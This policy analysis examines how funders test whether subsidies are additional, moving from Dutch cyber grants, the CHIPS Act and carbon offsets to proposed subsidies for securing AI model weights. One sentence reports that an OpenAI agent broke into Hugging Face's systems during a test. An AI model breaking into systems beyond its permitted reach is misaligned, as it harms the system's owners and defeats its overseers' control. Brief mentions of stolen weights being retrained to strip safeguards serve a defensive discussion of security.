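A small Dutch program, *Mijn Cyberweerbare Zaak* (My Cyber Resilient Business), has tried taking applications both before and after firms make their purchases. It pays half the cost of basic security measures such as backups, antivirus software and staff training, up to €1,250, for firms with fewer than 50 workers. Because the sums are so small, the program falls under separate European rules for minor aid, which do not require firms to apply before work begins.

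The Dutch *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023), published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, set up a €300,000 subsidy pilot. Firms applied with a valid quote from a supplier and then had three months to buy and install the product. The quote suggested that a firm had not yet bought the product but did not prove that it would, so officials planned to check 20 to 30 percent of the firms afterwards.

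The next round reversed the order, so that firms had to buy first and apply afterwards. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken van 28 augustus 2024* (2024) required an invoice and proof of payment with the application, so that officials could verify that the firm had carried out the work. It refused measures that firms had bought and installed before the opening day, 2 September 2024. An invoice dated 3 September thus proves that the firm bought the product after the subsidy became available, and that it was willing to pay the whole price before knowing whether it would get anything back.

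Suppose a backup system costs €2,500 and the subsidy is €1,250. If approval comes first, a firm will buy the system if it values it at more than €1,250. If the firm must buy first and sees a 75 percent chance of approval, the share the ministry expected to approve, it expects to pay about €1,560 after the subsidy. Firms that value the system at between €1,250 and €1,560 will therefore buy it only if approval comes first. These would be additional purchases, because none of these firms would pay the full €2,500. Firms that value the system at more than €2,500 will buy it under either order.

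Requiring purchase first therefore gives better proof of delivery but probably lowers additionality. It also fits poorly with the program's stated purpose of reducing small firms' financial obstacles, because a firm has to find the full €2,500 before it can apply. This may not matter much for a purchase around the price of a laptop, but if a project costs several months' revenue, the rule could exclude the firms that need the money most.

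In *Subsidy for cyber resilient businesses (MCZ)*, a page about the 2025 round, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency told firms to apply before they bought anything. But the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken van 10 juli 2025* (2025) required an invoice and a bank statement, so a firm that followed this advice would have had nothing to attach. The amendments for the current round, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), do not change that requirement. The HSD Foundation's *Grant for Cyber Resilience for Small Businesses Open Today* (2026), an announcement from a Dutch security network, also describes a firm that checks its defenses, buys a measure and then applies.

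The opening date could lead firms to postpone purchases, but the ministry gave them little time to do so. It published the terms three days before the round opened in 2024, four days before in 2025, and five days before in 2026. It said it did this because firms would benefit from a quick start. Short notice will do less to prevent postponement as the rounds become annual, because a firm that needs new antivirus software in June can now guess that a subsidy may arrive by September.

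Most of the later changes deal with fraud. To catch companies posing as security suppliers, the ministry began in 2025 to refuse purchases that did not match what the supplier normally sold. In 2026, it barred firms from buying from their own subsidiaries. Another change in 2026 addresses deadweight by ending the subsidy for regular running costs, such as maintenance, new versions of existing software, and subscriptions that include some security. Firms would have kept paying for most of these anyway.

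Applicants to the pilot were also asked whether they would have made the investment without the subsidy, and officials did not use the answer to decide who qualified. This was a good idea for evaluation because a firm could admit that it would have bought the product anyway without hurting its application, although it might still have worried about the next round. More than 1,100 applications arrived in 2025. The largest group, 18 percent, came from the information and communications sector, whose small firms are presumably among the most likely to buy security without help.

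### Counterfactuals and funding gaps

For large research grants that need individual approval, the Commission's 2022 framework for research aid also requires the company to describe what it would do with the aid and what it would do without it. The Commission looks for evidence of this in documents such as board papers, risk assessments, financial reports and internal business plans. Aid may cover no more than the net extra cost of the subsidized project compared with the alternative.

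Suppose a company says it would build a secure facility for $40 million with aid, or upgrade an old one for $25 million without it. The new facility would also save $5 million in running costs. The net extra cost is $10 million, which is the most the state can pay. If the company persuades officials that the alternative was a $15 million upgrade, the limit rises to $20 million.

The company would not need to forge anything, because large companies routinely consider several options before investing, and one that had already settled on the $40 million facility may have a genuine study of the $15 million upgrade in its files. An official can confirm that the study exists, but it is much harder to tell whether the board would have chosen the upgrade without the subsidy. The best evidence is papers that predate any talk of a subsidy. After a program has run for some years, there may be no such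 papers, because managers write every proposal knowing that an official might read it.

When the alternative is to do nothing, the framework allows only as much aid as the project needs to become sufficiently profitable, judged against the returns that the company or its industry normally requires. This funding-gap calculation adds up the project's expected costs and returns over its life, discounting later ones because money next year is worth less than money now.

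Suppose a cloud company is considering a $50 million high-security data center, for which customers would pay an extra $8 million a year over ten years. If the company requires a 10 percent return, those payments are worth $49.2 million today, which leaves a funding gap of $0.8 million, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the forecast of customer payments.

| Forecast extra income per year | Required return | Funding gap |
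|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 10% | $0.8 million |
| $8 million | 12% | $4.8 million |
| $7 million | 10% | $7.0 million |
| $7 million | 12% | $10.4 million |

None of these forecasts is unreasonable, but the gap in the last row is more than twelve times the gap in the first. The company knows far more than the official about which forecast is right, and it has a strong interest in having the last one accepted.

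The calculation is even less reliable for most security projects, which earn no income. The company has to estimate how likely a serious breach is and how much the system would reduce that likelihood, and an official would have almost nothing to check these estimates against.

The Commission is moving toward simpler methods in some areas, including environmental and energy aid. According to White & Case's *EU State aid reform continues in the energy sector*, the current regulation typically limits aid to the difference in cost between the aided project and the alternative the company would have chosen without aid. The draft would let governments pay a percentage of the total investment instead. Officials would no longer have to argue about the alternative, but a company whose alternative costs $35 million would get as much toward a $40 million project as one whose alternative costs $10 million.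 A lower percentage could reduce total spending, but both companies would still get the same amount.

### Repayment and the American chip grants

A funder that distrusts a recipient's profit forecast can use a repayment rule, often called a clawback, which requires the recipient to return part of the aid if the project turns out to be more profitable than forecast.

If the cloud company forecasts $7 million a year, receives $7 million in aid and then earns $8 million a year, the extra income is worth $6.1 million today. A rule that takes half of the excess recovers about $3.1 million, so the company keeps $3.9 million of the aid, nearly five times what it needed. Taking all of the excess would recover the whole overpayment, but the company would gain nothing by earning more than its forecast.

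Repayment rules depend on whether a project earns more than forecast, not on whether the company would have gone ahead without the subsidy. A company that would have built a data center anyway repays nothing if it earns what it predicted. A company that needed the full subsidy must still repay if luck pushes its earnings above the forecast. The rules are also hard to apply to purely defensive projects, because a year without a breach does not appear in the accounts as profit.

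The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. In its 2023 call for applications, the Commerce Department required companies to submit detailed financial projections, which it used to negotiate the size of each grant. It expected most grants to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital costs. A company that received more than $150 million also had to share with the government part of any cash flow that exceeded its projections by an agreed margin. The total it had to share was capped at 75 percent of its grant.

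Such tests are hard to apply to a large company like the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and was building it in 2021, more than a year before Congress provided the money. European rules would probably have excluded that plant. But TSMC may have expected a subsidy when it started building, because members of Congress had been proposing one since 2020. Its grant of up to $6.6 billion also supported a second and a third plant, announced later. It is reasonable to guess that the grant added less to the first plant than to the other two, but the dates are not enough to confirm this.

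The same law gave chipmakers a 25 percent tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35 percent, without requiring them to show that they needed it. The grants, which did require companies to show need, were therefore often the smaller part of the public contribution. For example, a company that had to justify a grant worth 10 percent of its project's cost could receive another 25 percent through the tax credit.

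The repayment terms also proved easy to abandon. In August 2025, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. Intel announced that the deal would also end the repayment and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. A clause lasting ten or twenty years depends on later governments to enforce it. The draft European regulation would shorten this period for infrastructure projects by requiring governments to recover excess aid for only ten years, instead of over the project's whole economic life.

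### How much deadweight gets through

The most thorough evidence on tests of this kind comes from carbon offsets. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program, buyers in rich countries could count emission cuts in poorer countries toward their own targets. The cuts had to come from projects that would not have gone ahead without the income from offsets. Developers argued that their projects met this condition using financial forecasts or evidence of other obstacles, and outside auditors checked their claims.

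*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) studied wind farms in India, many built with offsets and many without. It identified approved projects that appeared more attractive than farms that investors had built without offset income. Investors would very likely have built these projects anyway, since they were willing to build on poorer sites without help. By this measure, at least 52 percent of the approved offsets went to such projects.

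That figure is a minimum, because the method finds only the blatant cases, unless the investors who built without offsets had advantages that the data did not show, such as cheaper loans. In that case it could be too high. The result still casts doubt on the tests, because wind farms ought to be fairly easy to judge. They all sell the same product, and an auditor can look up the wind speed and the price of electricity, whereas nobody publishes comparable figures for the value of a firewall.

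Deadweight does more harm in carbon offsets than in security grants. A company that buys a worthless offset emits carbon that the offset does not cancel, so emissions rise. A security grant that pays for something the firm would have bought anyway wastes public money but does not make anyone less secure.

American states and cities offer tax breaks and grants to companies that might locate or expand there, and many require the company to declare that it would not come "but for" the incentive. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. If each company gets $1 million, each changed decision costs between $4 million and $50 million. Bartik also thought that many of the studies overestimated the effect.

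These percentages should not be applied to security. An incentive is usually small compared with the differences in wages, land and transport between sites, so it seldom changes where a company locates. A grant that halves the price of a security measure is large compared with that price. The weakness of the declaration does carry over, since a company that has already chosen its site can sign it without giving anything up.

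Neither result measures how much deadweight the tests prevented. Some developers presumably never applied because they knew they would fail, and without a test the share of worthless offsets might have been 80 percent instead of 52. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to compare similar programs with and without a test, or randomly choose which applicants face one.

### What strict tests cost

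Suppose 100 firms each apply for a $100,000 grant to cover the whole cost of a security project, and half of them would carry out their projects anyway. A funder that pays every firm spends $10 million and gets 50 additional projects, so each additional project costs it $200,000.

Now suppose the funder introduces a test that costs each applicant $10,000 in staff time and consultants' fees. The test screens out 40 percent of the firms that do not need the money, but also 20 percent of those that do. The funder pays 70 firms, 40 of which needed the grant. Grants and paperwork together cost $8 million, which is again $200,000 per additional project, but ten fewer additional projects go ahead.

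The test performs worse if the firms that do not need the money are better at paperwork, which is quite likely. A large company has lawyers, a finance department and old board papers, while a firm with twelve employees may need the money but have no document that proves it, or may see the forms and not apply. If the test catches only 20 percent of the firms that do not need the money, the funder pays 40 firms of each kind, and half of the grants are deadweight, the same share as with no test.

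Testing for additionality also takes time. The first final grant under the CHIPS Act came in September 2024, about two years after the law passed. The financial review was only one cause of the delay, since the Commerce Department also had to hire staff, write rules and negotiate contracts. A similar delay in a security subsidy would leave firms exposed if they waited for approval before acting.

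One argument for accepting some deadweight is that when the state pays for a project a firm would have carried out anyway, it transfers money from taxpayers to the firm's owners without using extra engineers or equipment. Taxpayers may object with good reason. The loss to society as a whole comes from the taxes that fund the subsidy, which discourage some work and investment.

Suppose raising a dollar in taxes costs society 20 cents, and each additional project prevents $300,000 of harm to people outside the firm. Without the test, the 50 additional projects prevent $15 million of harm. They use $5 million of resources, and raising $10 million in taxes costs another $2 million, so society gains $8 million. With the original test, a smaller share of the grants is deadweight, but society gains only $5.6 million, because the 40 additional projects prevent $12 million of harm and the projects,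 taxes and paperwork cost $6.4 million.

The comparison changes if the budget is fixed. If the funder has only $5 million, it can pay 50 of the 100 applicants. Without a test, about 25 of the funded projects will be additional, compared with about 29 if it chooses among the 70 that pass the test. Wrongful rejections matter less here because another firm takes the rejected firm's place, but applicants have still spent $1 million on paperwork for about four more additional projects. The argument for tolerating deadweight is also weaker where a few recipients could absorb most of the money, since the deadweight is then a large transfer to a handful of owners.

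How much proof of additionality is worth requiring also depends on the size of the grant. The Dutch ministry estimated that its 2024 application took each firm 40 minutes, which it valued at €36. If 1,050 firms applied, the total would be 3.78 percent of the budget. If a firm also spent ten hours documenting what it would have done without the grant, that would cost €540 at the same hourly rate, or 43 percent of the largest possible grant. For a grant of €50 million, a €500,000 review of the company's budgets and board papers would cost 1 percent of the grant, and would save money if it cut the grant by more than €500,000.

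European law roughly requires stronger evidence of additionality for larger grants. Very small grants need no test, most others need only a dated application, one-off aid to large companies requires some evidence that the aid changes what the company does, and the largest research grants require a full counterfactual analysis. The rules are weakest in the middle of the range, where a company can qualify for several million euros under a general scheme just by applying before it signs a contract. For grants of that size, a funder could reasonably check the company's earlier budgets too.

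## Testing additionality in subsidies for protecting AI model weights

A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more training an AI model, but the finished model consists of numbers, called weights, that fit on a few hard drives. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it has no way to get the stolen copy back.

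RAND, an American research organization, sorts protection for model weights into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each would probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort and move on. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders. SL4 stops most routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 stops most of those states' top-priority operations.

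A company has its own reasons to reach the lower security levels, because criminals who stole its weights could extort the company or sell the weights to a competitor. The highest levels mostly benefit other people, because a foreign government could use stolen weights for hacking or weapons research without competing for the company's customers. A subsidy for SL4 or SL5 is therefore more likely than one for SL2 to pay for security the company would not have bought itself.

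### What governments pay for so far

Two large public measures of 2026 concern AI and security, and neither includes a grant for protecting weights. One is a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft. Its only clause on grants required the budget office to check whether existing programs had money for developing AI tools that find software vulnerabilities.

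Britain announced about £600 million of AI security funding in October. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £120 million for the government's AI Security Institute and £130 million for the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and the wider economy, among other items, but nothing specifically for protecting AI companies' model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of credits for using their models in biosecurity work.

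Some public research is useful for weight security without being aimed at it. For example, the US defense research agency DARPA runs a program called TRACTOR to automatically rewrite old software in a safer programming language. The government may also provide support that the public cannot see. Tucker (2026) reported in August that officials and companies were working together in secret (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*).

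Several proposals would go further. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. It would include hardware and software research, a small prototype facility, and eventually full-scale SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, proposes using presidential emergency powers to speed up construction of secure data centers for the Defense Department. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher 2026) argues that the security of the leading AI companies should be a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

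A subsidy can be a service instead of money. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to strengthen security at AI developers. Three enforce common standards, and the fourth relies on voluntary cooperation, which could include giving developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. If a company already pays a private firm to test its defenses, free government tests could replace that spending, just as a grant could.

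### Would companies build an SL5 data center anyway?

IFP writes that a highly secure AI data center is "unlikely to happen without US government support". If that is right, companies would spend close to nothing on such a facility without a subsidy, and almost all of the subsidy would be additional.

IFP gives two economic reasons. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, AI companies are in a race, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind unless its rivals do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the documents for Anthropic's share offering to mean that the company will not slow the pace of AI development by itself and wants most such measures to apply across the industry. This offers some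 support for the second reason because, although it concerns speed and not security, the competitive pressure is the same.

The claim is most convincing for things that companies cannot buy. The US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself, and IFP argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of state hackers. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Companies also could not have bought classified intelligence about the people trying to steal from them, however much they would have spent without a subsidy.

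The case against starts with the companies' resources. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. A $30 billion facility would equal less than 4 percent of those commitments. OpenAI promised $1 billion to improve the cybersecurity of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Some of that consists of AI tools and training, which may cost OpenAI less than their stated value, but a company short of money for security would be unlikely to make such an offer. Shortage of cash was the usual explanation for why small firms add more than large ones, and it hardly applies here. (Anthropic's commitments do far exceed its cash, so a new expense would still compete with computing power.)

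AI companies also have a commercial reason to invest in security. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, notes that they need security solutions to win customers in regulated industries. Banks and hospitals are unlikely to demand SL5, but winning their business could justify part of the investment needed to reach it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This might lead it to spend more on protecting outsiders than an ordinary company would, but the duty is too vague for an evaluator to estimate how much more.

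Even if no company would build an SL5 data center without a subsidy, most of the money spent on one might not be additional. Suppose the facility costs $30 billion, and an ordinary data center with the same computing power costs $24 billion. A company that needs the computing power would have spent the $24 billion anyway. If the government pays half of the total, it spends $15 billion and gets $6 billion of extra investment, a total effect of 0.4. Subsidizing only the security features would avoid this, as long as engineers could separate the cost of those features from that of the rest of the building.

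Even if IFP's claim is true, a subsidy could achieve nothing. "Government support" could mean intelligence, permits or a legal requirement that binds every competitor, and if companies lack one of these, a grant will not replace it. The claim seems right for a complete SL5 facility in the next few years, much less certain for individual parts of one, and probably wrong for SL3. IFP's proposed order of work would allow a partial test. After paying for the feasibility study and the prototype, the government could give companies the design and ask whether any would build it without a subsidy, or with a smaller one.

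### Reading a baseline from documents

A funder that wants to pay only for additional measures needs a list of what each company would do without the subsidy. The list can start with the measures the company has promised and those the law requires. These measures are not additional, unless the company would have broken or weakened its promise without the subsidy.

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will protect more dangerous models. When IFP wrote its plan, Google DeepMind's framework called for SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and IFP found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a funder would have to use dated copies. An auditor can check a promise to reach a named security level, but a promise of "appropriate" security excludes almost nothing from a subsidy.

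A company can also weaken a promise shortly before it has to keep it. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic put its next security standard into effect, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. If a grant had paid for that protection, the protection might have been additional even though Anthropic had previously promised it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives such promises some legal weight. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law lets each company choose its level of protection and change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company deciding whether to complete $20 million of promised measures, avoiding damage to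 its reputation is probably a stronger reason to do so than avoiding the fine. An auditor should therefore count the promise as strong evidence of what the company would have done, but not as proof.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment that holds them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and any others they expect. This minimum is roughly SL3. Measures against criminals and insiders are therefore hard to describe as additional for a company that sells its models in Europe. Measures against states are a less clear case, because a company and a regulator can disagree about which attackers to expect.

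Part of the American baseline is not public. The June order created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to certain models. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not released the framework. An outside evaluator therefore cannot tell whether companies accepted security conditions when they joined, and a later subsidy could pay them for meeting conditions they had already accepted.

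Legal requirements may also change. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposed that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each, and station independent examiners inside companies. Under such a law, a measure that was additional when a company applied for a grant could become compulsory a year later. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If those included SB 53, a measure now required in California could become voluntary. A multi-year grant should therefore let the funder stop paying for a measure once the law requires it.

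Company accounts help less than the legal documents. American accounting rules do not require a company to report its security spending separately, and even a published total would include spending on protecting laptops, customer data and offices. It could show roughly how large a grant is compared with the company's security budget, but not whether the company would have bought a particular safeguard without the grant.

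### A $100 million grant, measure by measure

Suppose an AI company applies for help with $200 million of security measures, and the government agrees to pay half. An auditor finds that the law or a firm public pledge already requires $80 million of the work. The company had planned to do another $60 million of it two years later, and had no plans for the remaining $60 million.

| Measures | Cost | Grant | Without the grant | Added in the first two years | Added in the long run |
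|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already required | 80 | 40 | Done now | 0 | 0 |
| Planned for later | 60 | 30 | Done in two years | 60 | 0 |
| Not planned | 60 | 30 | Not done | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | | 120 | 60 |

*Millions of dollars.*

In the first two years, total spending is $120 million higher than it would have been without the subsidy, for a total effect of 1.2. The company has spent $100 million of its own money instead of $80 million, which looks like crowding in. But by the end of the third year, the company would have completed the planned measures on its own, so only $60 million of the spending is additional and the total effect is 0.6. The company has now spent $40 million less of its own money than it would have without the subsidy.

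Getting protection two years earlier may still be worth a lot, because a model's weights are most valuable to a thief before better models replace it. The funder should report the two effects separately, since the 1.2 figure leaves out the displacement and the 0.6 figure leaves out the earlier protection.

The result also depends on how fully the company would have kept its pledges without the grant. If it would have dropped $20 million of the required work, the total effect rises to 1.4 in the first two years and 0.8 in the long run.

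Paying only for the unplanned measures is cheaper. If the government pays half their cost, it spends $30 million to get $60 million of additional security, a total effect of 2. But the company will accept only if the measures are worth at least $30 million to it. If they would save the company $15 million, the government has to pay at least $45 million, and if they would benefit only outsiders, it has to pay the full $60 million.

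The original grant would work even in that last case, because the company receives $70 million for things it was going to do anyway, which is more than enough to cover its half of the unplanned measures. Some of that money persuades the company to accept the rest of the package, but the government pays more than it needs to. Bringing forward $60 million of spending by two years costs the company about $10 million if it requires a 10 percent annual return. The government could therefore pay the full $60 million for the unplanned measures and $10 million for the earlier start, and get everything the $100 million grant would have bought. The other $30 million of the grant goes to the company's owners.

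### Why the usual comparisons fail

An official can make this calculation only if the auditor has sorted the measures correctly. Evaluators of other subsidies avoid relying on such judgments by comparing many recipients with many similar unsubsidized firms, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

Suppose the government picks three of six AI companies at random for a grant. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if all three recipients then improved their security more than any of the other three, the chance of that happening by luck alone would be one in 20. Any less perfect result would be weaker evidence. The companies also affect each other, since they hire from the same pool of people and a thief who fails at one can try the next. The three without grants would therefore not show what the recipients would have done without the program.

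Comparing a company with its own past is no better when its spending is growing fast. Suppose a company spent $200 million on security last year, receives a $100 million grant and spends $450 million in total this year. Without the grant, it might have spent anything from $300 million to $500 million this year. The total effect is 1.5 if it would have spent $300 million and −0.5 if it would have spent $500 million, so the data fit both strong crowding in and more than full displacement.

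Unexpected events make forecasts harder still. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in gave OpenAI a new reason to tighten the controls on what its models can reach, and some of those controls would also make it harder for a thief to send weights out of the network. A plan OpenAI made in June would therefore have been a poor forecast of its security spending in December.

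Secrecy also makes additionality hard to test. An attacker could learn from a detailed weight-security budget which defenses a company has and which it lacks, so companies have good reason not to publish one. A government evaluator could see the budget under a confidentiality agreement, but other researchers could not check the evaluator's work.

### Tests for a handful of recipients

A funder can still learn something about individual measures, sites and contracts, of which there are many more than companies. Each of the following methods has a serious weakness, so it would make sense to combine two or three.

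Each company could write a sealed plan of its security measures, with dates and costs, before the government announces a subsidy. To keep the plan secret, the company could hold the file itself and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company later applies for a grant, it would give the file to an auditor, who would check that it matches the fingerprint. The grant would then exclude the measures in the plan, or cover only the cost of doing them sooner.

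The fingerprint proves when the company wrote the plan, but not that the plan was complete. Proposals for subsidies have been public since at least 2025, so a company could already leave out measures it plans to take, hoping to be paid for them. The plan is more credible if the company has something to lose by leaving measures out. For example, regulators could use the same document to judge whether the company takes security seriously, or insurers could use it to set premiums. The company would then have one reason to understate its plans and another to overstate them, and nobody knows whether the two would balance.

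**Measure-by-measure audits.** An auditor classifies each item in the application as required, planned or unplanned, as in the example. The auditor can use board papers, engineers' task lists, supplier quotes and job advertisements, which are harder to rewrite than a single budget. Mistakes waste money, but the loss is limited. If the auditor wrongly accepts $20 million of planned measures as unplanned, a funder that pays half spends $40 million instead of $30 million, and the long-run total effect falls from 2 to 1.5.

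The auditor should not depend on the companies for work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers to help assess the cyber capabilities of AI models, because the centers' contracts restrict outside work and they have no stake in the result. For the same reasons, these centers could audit subsidies. But even an independent auditor sees only the measures on the list, so a company can still cut its security spending elsewhere.

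A funder could stagger a subsidy across a company's 12 data centers, paying for six chosen by lot this year and the other six next year. If the first six install new safeguards and the others do not, the subsidy probably caused the difference. There are 924 ways to choose six sites out of 12, so luck is a much less likely explanation than it was with six companies.

The company can distort the comparison by moving money between sites. Suppose it would have spent $5 million at each of 12 sites without grants, and the first six each receive a $4 million grant. If the company also moves $2 million from each later site to an earlier one, it spends $11 million at each funded site and $3 million at each of the others. The $8 million difference suggests that each grant dollar raises spending by $2, but total spending has risen only by the amount of the grants, or $1 per grant dollar. To detect the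 shift, an evaluator would need spending data for all 12 sites from before and after the grants. The method also suits locks and tamper-resistant hardware better than software controls, which usually cover the whole company at once. If every site holds a copy of the same weights, a thief can target a site that has not yet received a grant.

In a **lowest-subsidy auction**, the funder defines a package of security measures and asks companies to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept to carry it out. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid, so no company can raise its payment by exaggerating its own need. Suppose the package costs $100 million. Company A would buy it without a subsidy, company B needs $40 million, and company C needs $70 million. Company A wins and receives $40 million, but the subsidy produces no additional security.

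An auction of this kind selects the company that needs the least help, which is often one that needs none. If the funder first uses sealed plans to exclude A, B wins and receives $70 million for $100 million of security it would not otherwise have bought, a total effect of about 1.4. But the two remaining bidders could easily guess each other's bids or agree on them. The method also fails if the government wants to protect every leading company, because a company that is certain to be funded has no reason to bid low.

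The government could hire attackers to try to steal a dummy file of weights, and pay the AI company if the attackers fail. The subsidy would then depend on protection instead of spending, and the company could choose the cheapest way to provide it. IFP proposes quarterly exercises led by American intelligence and military agencies, in which the attackers would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. Mitch and colleagues also include independent government penetration tests in the strictest of their four options.

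A company that passes a test has shown that its defenses worked, but it may have had those defenses without the subsidy, and a company that was already secure would collect the whole payment. The funder could test each company before the program and pay only for improvement, but companies would then have a reason to do badly on the first test. Results also depend partly on luck. If each team of attackers has a 20 percent chance of success, a company will pass all four quarterly tests about 41 percent of the time. More tests would reduce the role of luck, but every report on a successful attack also shows thieves how to repeat it, so the funder has to protect the results as carefully as the weights.

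### Routine controls and shared research

What a government subsidizes may matter more than how it tests for additionality. Hardware keys, access logs and background checks protect mainly the company that buys them, and large AI companies already need them to satisfy customers and regulators. A grant for these controls would probably have little total effect, even with careful audits.

Research on defenses against states is different, because a solution that works for one company can work for all of them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a model is hard to protect while many untrusted people are using it, and that developing even the option of defending some weights against states could take years. It suggests public research on secure ways for users to connect to a model, published as open protocols. IFP's list includes tamper-resistant hardware for AI clusters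 and software that engineers can mathematically prove to be free of certain errors.

Suppose a project to protect model weights costs $300 million and would be worth $100 million to each of five companies. None will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $500 million. If the government pays the whole cost, all $300 million is additional spending.

That assumes the companies would not have shared the cost, at $60 million each. They could organize this through their existing industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Kraprayoon argues that companies can fail to coordinate on defenses against states unless they see clear demand, and each would prefer the others to pay. A funder could test this by offering the last $100 million on condition that the companies put in $40 million each. If they accept, and would not have cooperated otherwise, each public dollar produces three dollars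 of research. If they refuse, the government can still pay the full amount after a delay of some months.

Who owns the results affects how much companies would have spent on the research without a subsidy. In the research consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, companies would contribute access to their models and computing power, and would keep full commercial rights to what they develop. Those rights make companies more willing to join, but also give them more reason to fund the research themselves. Any one company has less reason to pay for open protocols, so public money for them is more likely to be additional.

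Shared research can displace private work too. CSET writes that with government help in developing best practices, companies could reduce risks without devoting as many of their own resources to research. This is crowding out, but it could be efficient if five companies would otherwise each have solved the same problem. The funder should also check for displacement outside the AI companies. Chipmakers already sell processors that keep data encrypted while a program is using it, and a public project on the same technology might replace their research. Other public research would also be displaced if agencies followed Kraprayoon's suggestion to start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability.

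Security research protects model weights only once companies use it. IFP mainly wants the country to have the option of SL5, and accepts that companies might not install all the tools immediately. A project could therefore be fully additional as spending but add no protection for years. An advance market commitment, which Kraprayoon recommends for secure environments for large AI training runs, is one way to tie spending to protection. The government promises to buy, or help pay for, a product that meets a set specification, and pays nothing if nobody delivers one. It would still pay for a product that a supplier was about to launch anyway, unless the specification goes beyond what suppliers have already announced.

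### How a subsidy could weaken security

A program that pays only for unplanned measures gives companies a reason not to plan ahead. In the earlier example, the company could make its $60 million of later measures eligible for a $30 million grant by keeping them out of its official plan. Managers could do this without lying, by postponing the board's decision until the government had announced its terms. Delay is especially harmful with weights because later security improvements cannot undo a theft.

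Excluding pledged measures from a subsidy also discourages companies from making pledges. Suppose two companies each need $200 million of security measures. One has publicly pledged to complete $80 million of them, and the other has pledged nothing. If the government pays half the cost of whatever a company has not pledged, the first receives $60 million and the second $100 million. The pledge costs the first company $40 million in subsidy, which gives developers a reason to pledge less when they next revise their frameworks.

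The funder could use the strongest version of each company's framework from the two years before the announcement, so that a company gains nothing by weakening its framework late. This would not help a company that made strong pledges early. Alternatively, the funder could apply one baseline to every company, based on the industry's best practice. Careful companies would then no longer lose money for having made promises, but companies far below the baseline would get no help in reaching it, even though their improvements might be the most additional. For those companies, a legal requirement to reach the baseline would work better than a grant.

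Several new programs would also compete for the same cybersecurity specialists. The June executive order directs the government to hire more of them, while OpenAI has promised technical help to essential services and Britain is expanding its cyber defenses. As with physicists in the 1980s, some of the money would go to higher pay. Suppose a subsidized AI company hires ten experts in defending networks against foreign intelligence services, six from rival AI companies, two from government agencies and two from other industries. Its own audit would show ten additional specialists, but the leading AI companies as a group would have gained four, and the agencies that are supposed to warn them about foreign spies would have lost two.
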